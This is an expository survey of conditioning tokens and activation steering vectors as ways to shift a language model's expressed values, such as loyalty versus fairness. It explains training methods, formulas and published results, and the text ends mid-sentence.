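# Conditioning tokens and activation steering vectors as ways to control a language model's values

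## Two places to control a model's values

A large language model's answers to practical and moral questions favour some values over others. A developer can change that balance in two places without training a separate model for every preference. One is the input, where the developer can add a conditioning token, a discrete symbol whose effect on the output comes from training. The other is inside the network, where software can add a steering vector to the hidden activations while the model generates its answer. A steering vector is a direction in the space of those activations.

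Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a close friend has been stealing from work, and asks whether to report it. The operator (the business that runs the chatbot) wants the answer to weigh loyalty more and fairness less. The same two values affect people's own decisions about reporting. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) asked 83 people how likely they would be to report seven offences, ranging from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who put fairness further above loyalty tended to be more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28). In a second experiment, 142 people first wrote short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. On a seven-point scale, willingness to report a close friend then averaged 4.65 among the fairness writers and 3.96 among the loyalty writers. For strangers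 the averages were 5.48 and 5.37, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The operator wants a control with a similar effect, one that changes the advice about friends and leaves the advice about strangers roughly where it was.

### Where each control enters

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up an embedding, a list of numbers, for each one. The embedding is the starting point of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer makes two additions. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write them, for the residual stream h at position i, essentially as follows:

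h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ at the next layer = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

The first addition comes from attention, which brings in information from the current and earlier positions. Each attention head computes a query from the current position and a key from each of these positions, and the better a key matches the query, the more that position contributes. (A position's weight is proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where q is the query, k the key and d their dimension.) The second addition comes from a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

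A conditioning token enters the model before the first layer. The operator's software puts a token for "more loyalty, less fairness" next to the user's question. The token has its own position, embedding and residual stream, and it affects other positions only through attention. If it comes before the user's message, it can affect how the model processes the whole message. If it comes after, it can affect only later positions, so the representations of the user's words don't change.

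A steering vector adds no position. It changes the residual stream at positions that already exist, usually at one chosen layer. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) gives a compact formula for what the software adds at position t:

sₜ = mₜ · α · v

Here v is the steering vector, scaled to length one, and the steering coefficient α sets its strength and sign. The switch mₜ is 1 where the software steers and 0 where it doesn't, and the standard practice is to leave it at 1 everywhere. Researchers commonly obtain v by comparing activations on contrastive pairs, which are texts that differ only in whether they express the target value. With a loyalty vector, a positive coefficient should push the answer towards standing by the friend and a negative one away from it. The operator could add a fairness vector with a negative coefficient at the same time, or look for a single direction that runs from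 fairness to loyalty.

### What counts as a value

Most of these experiments borrow their lists of values from psychology. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. By this definition, a general concern for fairness is a value, while an opinion about one colleague's theft is an attitude. Schwartz (2022) adds that the trade-off among the values relevant to a situation guides action. The operator's request concerns such a trade-off, the weight of loyalty relative to fairness. The first study by Waytz and colleagues is also consistent with this view. Separate questionnaire scores for fairness and loyalty did not predict willingness to report, but the combined measure of one over the other did.

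Schwartz's theory arranges ten basic values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a wedge), benevolence, and universalism. The closer two values lie, the more similar the motives behind them. Achievement and power are neighbours because personal success and social standing strengthen each other. Achievement and benevolence lie far apart because pursuing one's own success tends to get in the way of helping others. Two oppositions summarise the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Schwartz reports support for this structure in samples from 67 nations.

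The circle predicts which other values should move when one does, and steering experiments can test this. In 2012, *Refining the theory of basic individual values* divided the circle into 19 values and tested the division on 6,059 people in 10 countries. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 20 values, spaces them 18 degrees apart, and sets the expected similarity of any two to the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbours get about 0.95, values five places apart get 0, and opposites get −1. The paper then compares these figures with the similarities among steering vectors, which it measures as shifts in the residual stream at one layer. The even spacing is the paper's simplification, since the theory mainly supplies the order of the values.

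Loyalty to a friend is closest to benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people one is often in contact with. Fairness to everyone is closest to universalism, which concerns the welfare of all people. The operator wants to raise one of these values and lower the other, but they are neighbours on the circle, so a control whose effects follow the circle will tend to move both in the same direction.

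Moral Foundations Theory, the other framework that recurs in this work, separates the two. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the view that human morality rests on several evolved systems that cultures elaborate into norms. These are usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. The theory doesn't arrange them in a circle or in fixed pairs of opposites. A recent revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Abootorabi and colleagues, who test this version too, group care and equality as "individualizing" foundations, and proportionality, loyalty and authority among the "binding" ones. A request for "less fairness" could therefore mean two different things. An operator who wants less equality is trading one family of foundations against the other, while one who wants less proportionality (less insistence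 that the friend get what he deserves) is trading between two members of the same family.

Loyalty is no more precise. van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that the decision to report wrongdoing also involves a trade-off between different loyalties, because employees belong to both narrow and more inclusive groups. If a developer strengthens "loyalty" without specifying to whom, the chatbot might side with the friend or with the whole firm. Which loyalty a trained token or a vector strengthens depends on its training examples.

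### Expressed values and held values

The operator can check what the chatbot writes, but the evidence so far gives reason to treat that as separate from whether the chatbot holds loyalty as a value. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies a distinction from economics to language models. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in reply to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the patterns in its choices in concrete scenarios.

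How well a model's stated values match its choices depends heavily on how the questions are asked. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once from abstract comparisons and once from choices in moral dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both, the rank correlation for Llama-3.1-405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions also allowed "equal preference" or "depends", because the weak preferences dropped out. When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, which mostly declined to choose. Each model's weights were the same throughout, so a single figure for how much a model "really" values loyalty would be hard to defend.

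*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) starts from the view that whether a system believes something depends on steady patterns in what it does and is disposed to do, whatever its architecture. Freedman and Toni asked language models from four families to choose between two options with graded attributes, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy and safety, and fitted a simple statistical model to the choices. The statistical model predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the attribute it identified as most important matched the one the language models named only 61% of the time. The choices were therefore systematic, but the language models' own accounts of them were a poor guide. On the paper's view of belief, a control that shifted choices steadily across many situations would come close to changing a held value, while one that only added the word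 "loyalty" to answers would not.

Few steering experiments go that far. Most measure only the expressed value, which is the value that shows up in what the model writes or chooses, whether or not the model holds it. Measuring even this takes care, because another language model usually judges the written answers. Kim and colleagues asked several models to score the same texts for the same values on a scale from −10 to 10. They found a sign-flip rate of 48%, meaning that the judges often disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed a value. The rate fell to a still substantial 29% when the judges ranked texts against one another instead.

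### Three kinds of input control

"Put it in the input" covers three different techniques. A trained-in code is a conditioning token learned together with the model's weights. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trace the idea through CTRL, a 2019 model whose codes came from facts such as which Reddit forum a text was from, and later work that marked stretches of training text with a "good" or "bad" token. They explain the appeal with a small piece of probability. Let c be the text so far, x the next token and f some feature of the text, such as its source. An ordinary model has to guess f from c:

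p(x | c) = Σ_f p(x | c, f) · p(f | c)

Whoever writes the text can change the last factor, p(f | c). If f stands for "loyalty first", a user who writes three outraged paragraphs about the friend lowers p(f | c), and the answer shifts away from loyalty. A model that receives f as an input predicts from p(x | c, f) directly, so it doesn't have to guess f from the text. The text still affects the answer, since c remains in the formula, but it no longer decides which value the model should favour.

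Most codes sit in the same token stream as everything else, where a user's words can still counteract them. Castillo and colleagues' model, Mancelle-3B, sends its 844 control units through a separate encoder that the text can draw on but can't alter. Its results therefore reflect both the training and the separate channel, and may not hold for a code that sits beside the user's message.

A lighter version keeps the model's weights frozen and trains only the input embedding of one new token. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) made such tokens for 15 behaviours, including answering in Spanish and keeping to 50 words. They trained each token to reproduce the effect of a written instruction, and they chose behaviours that a program can verify. None of the 15 is a value, so their results apply to loyalty and fairness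 only by analogy.

The third technique is a prompt, a plain-language instruction such as "weigh loyalty to friends more heavily than fairness", which requires no training specific to the control. Much of the evidence on values comes from prompts. Kim and colleagues tested ten models and 32 values, and their main results on steering use prompts. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the 16 values in its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and found that this often made its choices match the ranking less well. Their experiment included no trained token, so it doesn't show that values are hard to control through the input in general.

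Prompts and trained tokens both act through attention from positions in the input (Mancelle's encoder is an exception). But a prompt's effect depends on the model's general ability to follow instructions, while a trained token's effect depends on what its training rewarded. Radevski and colleagues point out that prompts with the same meaning can produce inconsistent behaviour. On single behaviours, their trained tokens did as well as written instructions, and the two together did better than either alone, which suggests they are not interchangeable.

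I expect conclusions drawn from success with a prompt to transfer better than those drawn from failure.

If some wording gets the chatbot to weigh loyalty more, the frozen weights can already produce that answer, and training has a fair chance of finding an embedding with the same effect. Failure with every wording is weaker evidence that a learned embedding would fail, because training can reach embeddings that correspond to no word. Prompting results are even less informative about a trained-in code, because training one changes the weights.

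### Five questions for the comparison

- When the operator asks for a certain amount of loyalty, how closely does the amount measured in the answers match it (the control's calibration)?
- What else changes, whether the model's fluency and general ability or other values and safety behaviour that the control was not meant to touch (spillover)?
- Can two or more controls work on the same response, as "more loyalty, less fairness" requires (composition)?
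- Does the control keep working on unfamiliar questions, late in a long conversation, and against a user who is trying to undo it?
- How much data, computation and access to the model does each method need?

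## How conditioning tokens are trained and what they learn

The embedding of a new token added to a model's vocabulary starts as an arbitrary list of numbers, so the model must learn through training to connect the token with a value such as loyalty. The standard method is conditional training, in which developers label texts for the value, put the label in front of each text, and continue training the model with ordinary next-token prediction.

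### Conditional training step by step

Suppose the operator has a large set of questions x with replies y. Some of the replies stand by the friend and some don't.

1. Score every reply for loyalty. The scores can come from people, from a classifier or from another language model.
2. Turn each score into a token c. Five bins would give five tokens, from "loyalty 1" to "loyalty 5".
3. Put the token in front of the question, so that the training text runs token, question, reply.
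4. Train the model on the log-likelihood of the reply, given both the question and the token.
5. When the chatbot is in use, insert the token for the level of loyalty the operator wants.

For a single example, the loss in step 4 is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Training lowers the average of this loss by adjusting the weights and the token embeddings together. Loyal replies have the label "loyalty 5" and replies that recommend turning the friend in have the label "loyalty 1", so training makes each kind of reply more probable after its own token. The model can predict both well only if its predictions depend on the token. With randomly shuffled labels, the token would carry no information about the reply, and the loss would be lowest when the token had no effect.

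Disloyal replies stay in the training data because they provide the contrast between the tokens. However, the loss does not measure whether the model follows a token. During training, the label describes a reply that already exists, but during use, the developer supplies the label first and relies on the model to produce a reply that would have received it.

Developers sometimes leave the token out of part of the training data, because otherwise a question without a token would be unlike anything the model was trained on. On examples without the token, the same loss trains the model to predict the level of loyalty from the question alone, as an ordinary model does.

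When there are tokens for several values, leaving some out lets the operator set a number for loyalty without having to set one for fairness. The software can also use predictions with and without a token to exaggerate the token's effect during generation, a technique that image-generation researchers call classifier-free guidance. If the token raises a word's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the software can apply that doubling twice to get 0.8, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one.

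### Codes from the source of a text

The earliest of the four main methods skipped the scoring step. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters from scratch on 140 GB of text. Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews and 45 Reddit forums each had their own code. The training software cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the source's code at the start of each one. It put more specific codes, such as a review's star rating, where they applied in the text. These are trained-in codes, because the model trained with them from the first step.

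With different codes, the same opening words led to different texts. After "My neighbor is", the model wrote a complaint about a jerk with the code for a relationships forum, and described a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool with the code for a legal forum. The codes could also change the stance of a text. After "Anarchism", the model wrote an encyclopedic description with the Wikipedia code, but a passage in favour of anarchism with the code for books. Nobody had labelled either source for political values, and the model learned this difference along with the others between encyclopedia articles and old books.

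Source codes are easy to assign, but few sources correspond neatly to a value. No forum, for example, contains only advice that is loyal but otherwise the same as advice elsewhere. Later work, such as the good and bad tags and Castillo and colleagues' Mancelle-3B, therefore moved towards labelling the content itself.

### Reward tokens in Quark

A developer who can score texts can build the code from the score. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, did this for toxicity, sentiment and repetition, starting from GPT-2. None of these is a value in Schwartz's sense, but the algorithm would work with any score. It runs in a loop:

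- The model completes a large set of prompts, and a reward function scores each completion.
- The software sorts the completions by score and cuts them into equal groups (five for toxicity). Each group gets a reward token, from r₁ for the worst to r₅ for the best.
- The model trains on completions from all the groups, each with its own token in front.
- The model completes the prompts again with the best token in front. The new completions join the pool, and the software sorts it again.

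The training objective, which the software maximises, adds a penalty to the conditional log-likelihood:

log p(y | x, r_k) − β Σₜ KL(p₀ ‖ p)

Here p₀ is the original model, and KL measures how far the new next-token probabilities are from the original ones. A larger β keeps the model closer to p₀. The reward tokens are learned embeddings, but training also updates all the model's weights, so they count as trained-in codes.

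To measure toxicity, Lu and colleagues generated 25 completions for each of 10,000 harmless test prompts. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 52% for GPT-2 to 3.5% for Quark with its best reward token, compared with 4.4% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and a lower value usually means more fluent text. It rose from 11.3 for GPT-2 to 12.5 for Quark and 14.3 for PPO.

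The most useful results for designing value tokens come from versions of the method with a part removed. Training only on the best group cut the toxicity figure further, from 3.5% to 1.4% on the validation prompts, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the variety of word pairs fell by almost half. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting to the best group. When they removed the tokens and trained on the best group, the toxicity figure was 14.6%. So the poor examples helped keep the text fluent and varied, and the tokens let the model learn from them without imitating them.

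Lu and colleagues also compared their sentiment tokens with the older CTRL codes. The Quark model continued negative openings positively 47% of the time, CTRL did so 19% of the time, and GPT-2 with no control almost never did. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of code, because Quark was trained directly on the sentiment score and the underlying models differ.

A reward token stands for a reply's rank within the pool, so its meaning changes as the pool changes. Toxicity fell in every group during training, so the middle token referred to cleaner text at the end than at the start. A "loyalty 3" token made this way would mark replies in the middle of the pool, which could be very loyal or hardly loyal at all.

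### Attribute strings in SteerLM

Quark handles one reward at a time, and Lu and colleagues left controlling several at once to future work. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts seven attributes, each with a level from 0 to 9, in a single string that might begin "quality:6, toxicity:0, humor:9". The string is ordinary text, unlike Quark's new symbols, but it is still a trained-in code because its effect comes from training.

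The method has four steps. First, Dong and colleagues trained an attribute prediction model on the Open Assistant dataset, in which people had rated the replies. Given a question and a reply, the model predicts the attribute string. Second, they used this model to label the training conversations, including 348,600 from a dataset with no attribute ratings. They used it even where human ratings existed, partly because raters misread instructions and differ in strictness, while a single model applies one standard throughout. Third, they trained a fresh copy of the base model on the replies with the conditional loss given above.

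The fourth step partly makes up for the lack of a test of whether replies match the requested attribute levels. The model generated replies to prompts that set quality to 9 and took the other levels from combinations in the training data. The attribute predictor then scored these replies, and the model trained on them for a second round, with the predicted labels in place of the requested ones.

GPT-4 judged SteerLM's replies to 80 questions. The version with 43 billion parameters scored 655.75 in total, against 629.25 for ChatGPT-3.5, and a 13-billion version also scored slightly higher than ChatGPT-3.5. But SteerLM was always run with quality and helpfulness set to 9 and everything else set to 0. The scores are evidence of good replies at that setting, but they don't show whether "humor:9" is funnier than "humor:3", which is the kind of question the operator has about loyalty.

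NVIDIA's researchers developed SteerLM further in *HelpSteer* (2023), which applied it to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, using a new dataset of ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. Researchers outside NVIDIA used SteerLM as a baseline. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), whose own method trains on written feedback from GPT-3.5, reports that its version of SteerLM drifted far from the model it started from and reached a very high perplexity. That version differs from the original in both labelling and training, so the original may not have the same problem. Still, the drift is consistent with SteerLM's loss, which has no penalty for drifting, unlike Quark's. In 2026, Castillo and colleagues were still using a SteerLM-style list of attributes as a comparison for Mancelle-3B.

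### Preference tokens and a second training stage

Of these four methods, *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to value tokens. Its preference tokens name a quality and a level, such as helpfulness 5 or honesty 3. Helpfulness and honesty each have five levels, which come from GPT-4's ratings of the training replies, and harmlessness has two. The base model is Mistral-7B.

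The first stage is the conditional training described above, on 114,000 examples. Guo and colleagues used equal numbers of examples with one, two and three preference tokens, so the model also trained on examples with some of the tokens missing.

The second stage trains on 120,000 pairs of replies and adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO). Ordinary DPO takes two replies to the same question and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. Guo and colleagues changed the rule that decides which reply is preferred. Each reply gets a total R = Σᵢ ωᵢgᵢ, where ωᵢ is the weight of quality i and gᵢ depends on whether the request mentions that quality:

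- gᵢ = −λᵢ |pᵢ − cᵢ| if a token requests level cᵢ and the reply's rating is pᵢ
- gᵢ = pᵢ if no token mentions quality i

A token might request a helpfulness of 3 without specifying honesty. If reply A is rated 3 for helpfulness and 4 for honesty, and reply B is rated 5 and 4, B would win without the token. With the token, equal weights and λ at 0.5, a value Guo and colleagues used, A scores 0 + 4 = 4 and B scores −1 + 4 = 3, so A wins. Higher honesty can still offset a missed helpfulness request. If B's honesty were 5, the two replies would tie, even though B's helpfulness is two levels above the request.

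GPT-4 scored the trained models on a scale of 1 to 10, with the following averages for each requested level:

| Training | Quality requested and scored | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | Helpfulness | 4.48 | 5.55 | 6.11 | 6.50 | 6.63 |
| First stage, then ordinary DPO | Helpfulness | 6.46 | 6.53 | 6.51 | 6.81 | 6.83 |
| Both stages | Helpfulness | 1.29 | 2.12 | 5.33 | 6.87 | 6.92 |
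| First stage only | Honesty | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.96 | 8.26 | 8.54 |
| First stage, then ordinary DPO | Honesty | 8.30 | 8.07 | 8.50 | 8.56 | 8.78 |
| Both stages | Honesty | 5.36 | 6.86 | 6.32 | 8.34 | 8.80 |

Conditional training alone gave the helpfulness token a range of about two points and the honesty token about half a point. The second stage widened these ranges to 5.6 and 3.4 points. Much of the gain was at the bottom of the scale, where the model became far better at being unhelpful or dishonest on request.

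A value token added early keeps its effect only if later training continues to reward the model for following it. In the rows for ordinary DPO, the helpfulness token's range shrank from about two points to 0.4, because DPO rewarded the better reply regardless of the token.

Guo and colleagues report an average score of 7.69 across helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 6.71 for the best method they trained on the same data without tokens. But they measured each of the three scores with its matching token, such as helpfulness with the helpfulness token. The honesty token had the best average of any single token, also 6.71. The harmlessness token raised the harmlessness score to 7.30, but helpfulness was only 4.09. An operator can therefore choose a suitable token for each kind of question, provided they can tell in advance which kind is coming.

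*Conditioned Language Policy* addresses the same problem for fine-tuning with rewards. It trains one model that can trade off conflicting objectives when it is used, so a developer doesn't have to maintain a separate model for each balance.

### Value conditioning without a token

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) train a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each of Schwartz's ten values. To change the value, the operator would load another adapter and leave the input unchanged. Despite the paper's title, the method uses no conditioning token.

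The training data could also be used for conditioning tokens. Nie and colleagues wrote 594 short descriptions of the ten values and turned them into 16,000 survey questions, each asking for a rating from 1 to 6. They recorded the usual answers of three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters. To weaken security, for example, they changed every answer about security to 1, left the other answers as they were, and fine-tuned each model on its edited answers.

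On new descriptions, ratings of the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings of the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6. A harder test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with its main value and with the verdict that someone less committed to that value would favour. Two people checked a sample of the labels and mostly found them reasonable. Nie and colleagues then measured how far probability moved towards the expected verdict, with partial credit for a neutral one:

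| Model | Fine-tuned on survey answers | DPO | Steering vectors (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 5.08 | 1.13 | 0.09 and −0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.58 | −3.59 | 0.72 and 0.96 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.50 | 0.29 | 1.18 and −0.41 |

The figures are percentages, averaged over the seven values with enough posts. Fine-tuning clearly beat steering here, but the comparison was between new weights and vectors, so it provides no evidence about conditioning tokens. The vectors also came from the survey descriptions, and Nie and colleagues chose the layer by its effect on survey answers. Another choice might have worked better on the forum posts.

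Raising values worked less well than lowering them, perhaps because the models already gave most values high ratings. When the target answers were 6 instead of 1, the average shifts in the intended direction were 0.6, 3.6 and 2.1. General ability changed little. Scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell by 1.3 to 2.3 points, and scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by 0.2 to 2.0 points.

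Conformity was the exception. Its survey ratings dropped as intended in all three models, but the verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues noticed that about three quarters of their conformity descriptions used words such as "follow", "obey" and "maintain", while the descriptions of most other values were about choosing or pursuing something. When they had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity descriptions in more active terms, the shift became positive in all three models (3.6, 2.8 and 2.0). Rewriting the descriptions of three other values in less active terms weakened their effects. The effect of the word "conformity" on the verdicts therefore depended on how its training descriptions were worded.

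### What a token comes to mean

The same dependence on training examples holds for tokens, and Bayes' rule makes it precise. The conditional loss is lowest when the model's predictions match the frequencies in the labelled data, which are

p(y | x, c) = p(y | x) · p(c | x, y) / p(c | x)

The first factor is how common the reply is without any label. The second, p(c | x, y), is how often the labelling process attaches label c to that reply. Adding the token therefore weights each reply's probability by how likely the reply is to get that label. The formula has no term for loyalty or honesty themselves, so the model learns to associate the token with whatever features of replies went with its label in the training data.

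If 600 of 1,000 replies favour honesty and a labeller judges each kind correctly 90% of the time, the labeller will mark 540 of the 600 as "honest", along with 40 of the other 400. Of the 580 replies with the "honest" token, 540 (93%) favour honesty. A model that matched these frequencies perfectly would therefore favour honesty only 93% of the time when given that token. Bayes' rule gives the same result. It multiplies the original 60% by 0.9/0.58, or about 1.55, where 0.9 is the fraction of honest replies that get the token and 0.58 is the fraction of all replies that do.

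The same labeller does much worse with a rare value. If only 100 of the 1,000 replies favoured honesty, 90 of them would get the "honest" label, and so would 90 of the other 900. Half of the replies used to train the token would not favour honesty. An operator who wants a token for an unusual position, such as loyalty to a friend who has committed a serious crime, needs either far more accurate labels or a dataset in which such replies are common.

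Real labels can be noisy. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) measured how closely paid raters agreed about the same replies, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In the first round, agreement was 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence. It rose to 0.79 and 0.43 after they clarified the guidelines, assigned more raters to each reply and removed about half of all annotations. Low agreement limits how accurate the labels can be, though raters who agree can still share a mistake. Values are probably no easier to rate than helpfulness, given how often Kim and colleagues' judge models disagreed.

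Random labelling errors weaken a token's effect, while systematic errors and real correlations between attributes change what the token means. In the HelpSteer2 data, ratings of helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so a token trained on the helpfulness ratings alone would be close to a correctness token. In the older HelpSteer data, helpfulness also had a correlation of 0.26 with verbosity, so a token trained on those ratings would tend to produce longer answers as well. Labelling several attributes should help, because if the string already states the length, the model doesn't have to infer it from the helpfulness level. Wang and colleagues make this argument for models that score replies, and the same reasoning applies to models that write them. It works only if the data contain enough replies whose ratings on the two attributes differ, and with a correlation of 0.94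 there are few.

Keskar and colleagues, for example, combined CTRL's code for a diet forum with its codes for translating between English and German. The translation stayed coherent across several lines, which the translation codes alone had not achieved. The diet posts in the training data ran over several lines, while the translation data consisted of single lines in shuffled order, so the model had learned to associate the diet code with connected lines as well as with dieting.

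A token for loyalty could pick up extra meanings in the same way. If most of the loyal replies in the data are warm and informal, and most of the fair ones cite company policy, the "loyalty 5" token will produce warmth as well as loyalty, or perhaps instead of it. The developer can reduce this by collecting loyal and disloyal replies to the same questions, in the same style, and by checking that the label can't be guessed from a reply's length or tone.

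Because of the factor p(y | x), a token can also only change the weights of replies that the data already make possible. If no training reply ever combined high loyalty with low fairness, the formula does not specify how to reply for that combination, and the model has to extrapolate from the separate tokens. Dong and colleagues avoided the problem in their fourth step by requesting only combinations that had occurred.

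Developers can also use Bayes' rule to train the token. SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues introduced, combines an ordinary model for p(y | x) with an attribute predictor for p(c | x, y) to determine which replies the token should make more likely. According to NVIDIA's documentation, training starts from an original SteerLM model and brings it closer to that target. The token's effect therefore follows the predictor's labels more closely, including the predictor's mistakes.

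### Training one embedding in a frozen model

All the tokens described so far require new weights for the whole model. For a learned input embedding, the kind that Radevski and colleagues used, the developer writes an instruction, such as "weigh loyalty to friends more heavily than fairness", and records the frozen model's next-token probabilities when the instruction is in the input. The developer then replaces the instruction with a single new embedding e and adjusts e until the probabilities match as closely as possible. One way to write the loss is

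L(e) = Σₜ KL( p(· | x, instruction, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, e, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

The gradient passes through the whole network but changes only e. In a model of CTRL's width, that means training 1,280 numbers instead of 1.63 billion.

This procedure needs no loyalty scores because the instruction replaces the label. The token's meaning therefore depends on how the frozen model responds to the instruction. If the instruction makes the chatbot talk warmly about friendship but still advise the user to report the theft, a well-trained token will reproduce that answer.

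## How steering vectors are built and applied

A developer can build a steering vector for loyalty without training anything, by running the model on some texts that express loyalty and some that don't. The vector is the difference between the two sets of activations.

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method as activation addition. It needs only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The software pads the shorter prompt to the same number of tokens as the longer one, runs the model on each, and takes the difference between their activations entering a chosen layer. It then multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds it to the activations of the user's prompt. Earlier researchers had found steering vectors by gradient descent, which requires a new search for every vector.

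In GPT-2-XL, adding a vector for the topic of weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. Toxicity, which is closer to a value, was harder to change. Steering lowered the average toxicity score of the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112, but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8. In the newer Llama 3, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108.

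A steering vector built from a single pair of prompts also captures any unintended differences between them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs.

### Contrastive activation addition step by step

To make a loyalty vector this way, the operator would do the following:

1. Write several hundred questions with two answer options, one loyal and one not. A question might describe a friend who inflates his expenses, with the options of talking to him privately or telling his manager.
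2. Make two copies of each question. One ends with the letter of the loyal option, and the other ends with the letter of the alternative.
3. Run the frozen model on both copies and record the residual stream at the answer letter, at one layer.
4. Subtract the activations within each pair and average the differences.
5. While the chatbot generates an answer, multiply this average by the steering coefficient and add it at the chosen positions.

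For N questions, steps 4 and 5 are

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − a(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻)]

h′ₜ = hₜ + αv

Here a(p, c) is the activation at the chosen layer for question p followed by answer letter c. The plus sign marks the loyal answer and the minus sign marks the alternative. Each question appears once with each answer, so v equals the mean activation for the loyal answers minus the mean activation for the alternatives.

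The two copies differ by a single letter, so subtracting their activations removes most of the effect of the question's topic and wording. The activations for "A" and "B" also differ regardless of what the options mean, but this difference averages out if the loyal option is A in half of the questions and B in the rest.

The activation at the answer letter can carry information about a value because it can reflect the content of the chosen option as well as the letter itself. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by letting Llama 2 continue after the letter, and found that it typically went on to justify the option.

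### A two-dimensional example

Real residual streams are large (GPT-2-XL's has 1,600 dimensions), but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the first coordinate tracks loyalty and the second tracks the length of the answer. The loyal texts have a mean activation of (3, 1) and the others have a mean of (1, 0), so the steering vector is

v = (3, 1) − (1, 0) = (2, 1)

If the activation during generation is (2, 0.5) and the coefficient is 0.5, the steered activation is

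(2, 0.5) + 0.5 × (2, 1) = (3, 1)

The activation has moved by 1 on loyalty and by 0.5 on length, so the vector also makes the answer longer. The operator has to fix this by changing the data, because any coefficient keeps the two changes in a ratio of two to one. If loyal and disloyal texts had the same average length, say 0.5 on the second coordinate, the vector would be (2, 0) and the steered activation would be (3, 0.5).

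Trained tokens have the same problem with their labels. Matched copies that differ by only one letter reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the loyal options may be consistently warmer than the alternatives.

The example also shows why coefficients from different papers are hard to compare. The vector (2, 1) has a length of √5, or about 2.24. If the software first scales it to length one, the same shift requires a coefficient of 1.12 instead of 0.5.

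### Choosing the layer, positions and coefficient

Developers usually choose the layer by trying all of them. Panickssery and colleagues steered at each layer with coefficients of 1 and −1, and measured the change on questions not used to build the vector. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13-billion-parameter version.

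Very early layers are a poor source of vectors for these behaviours. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, the activations separated by the answer's meaning only from about a third of the way through the network. A vector from layer 13 also worked when added at other layers, including some earlier ones, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 17, possibly because the model has already used the relevant information by then.

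Methods differ more in which positions they steer. Activation addition keeps one difference for each token of the original prompts and adds these differences at a chosen place in the user's prompt. Contrastive activation addition adds a single vector at every position after the user's prompt, which steers the answer without changing the representation of the question. However, adding the vector at every generated token limits how large it can be before the text deteriorates, and Panickssery and colleagues suggest steering fewer positions.

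"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" sets the coefficient by trial and error. GPT-4 and human readers both judged that larger values made the text worse, so the paper limits the range, and its example answers use 2 and −2. It gives the vectors for different behaviours the same length, but it uses one coefficient for all layers when searching for the best layer. The residual stream generally grows as it passes through the network, so an addition of a given size changes later layers proportionally less, which may have affected the choice of layer.

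Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, handle this by expressing the strength as a fraction:

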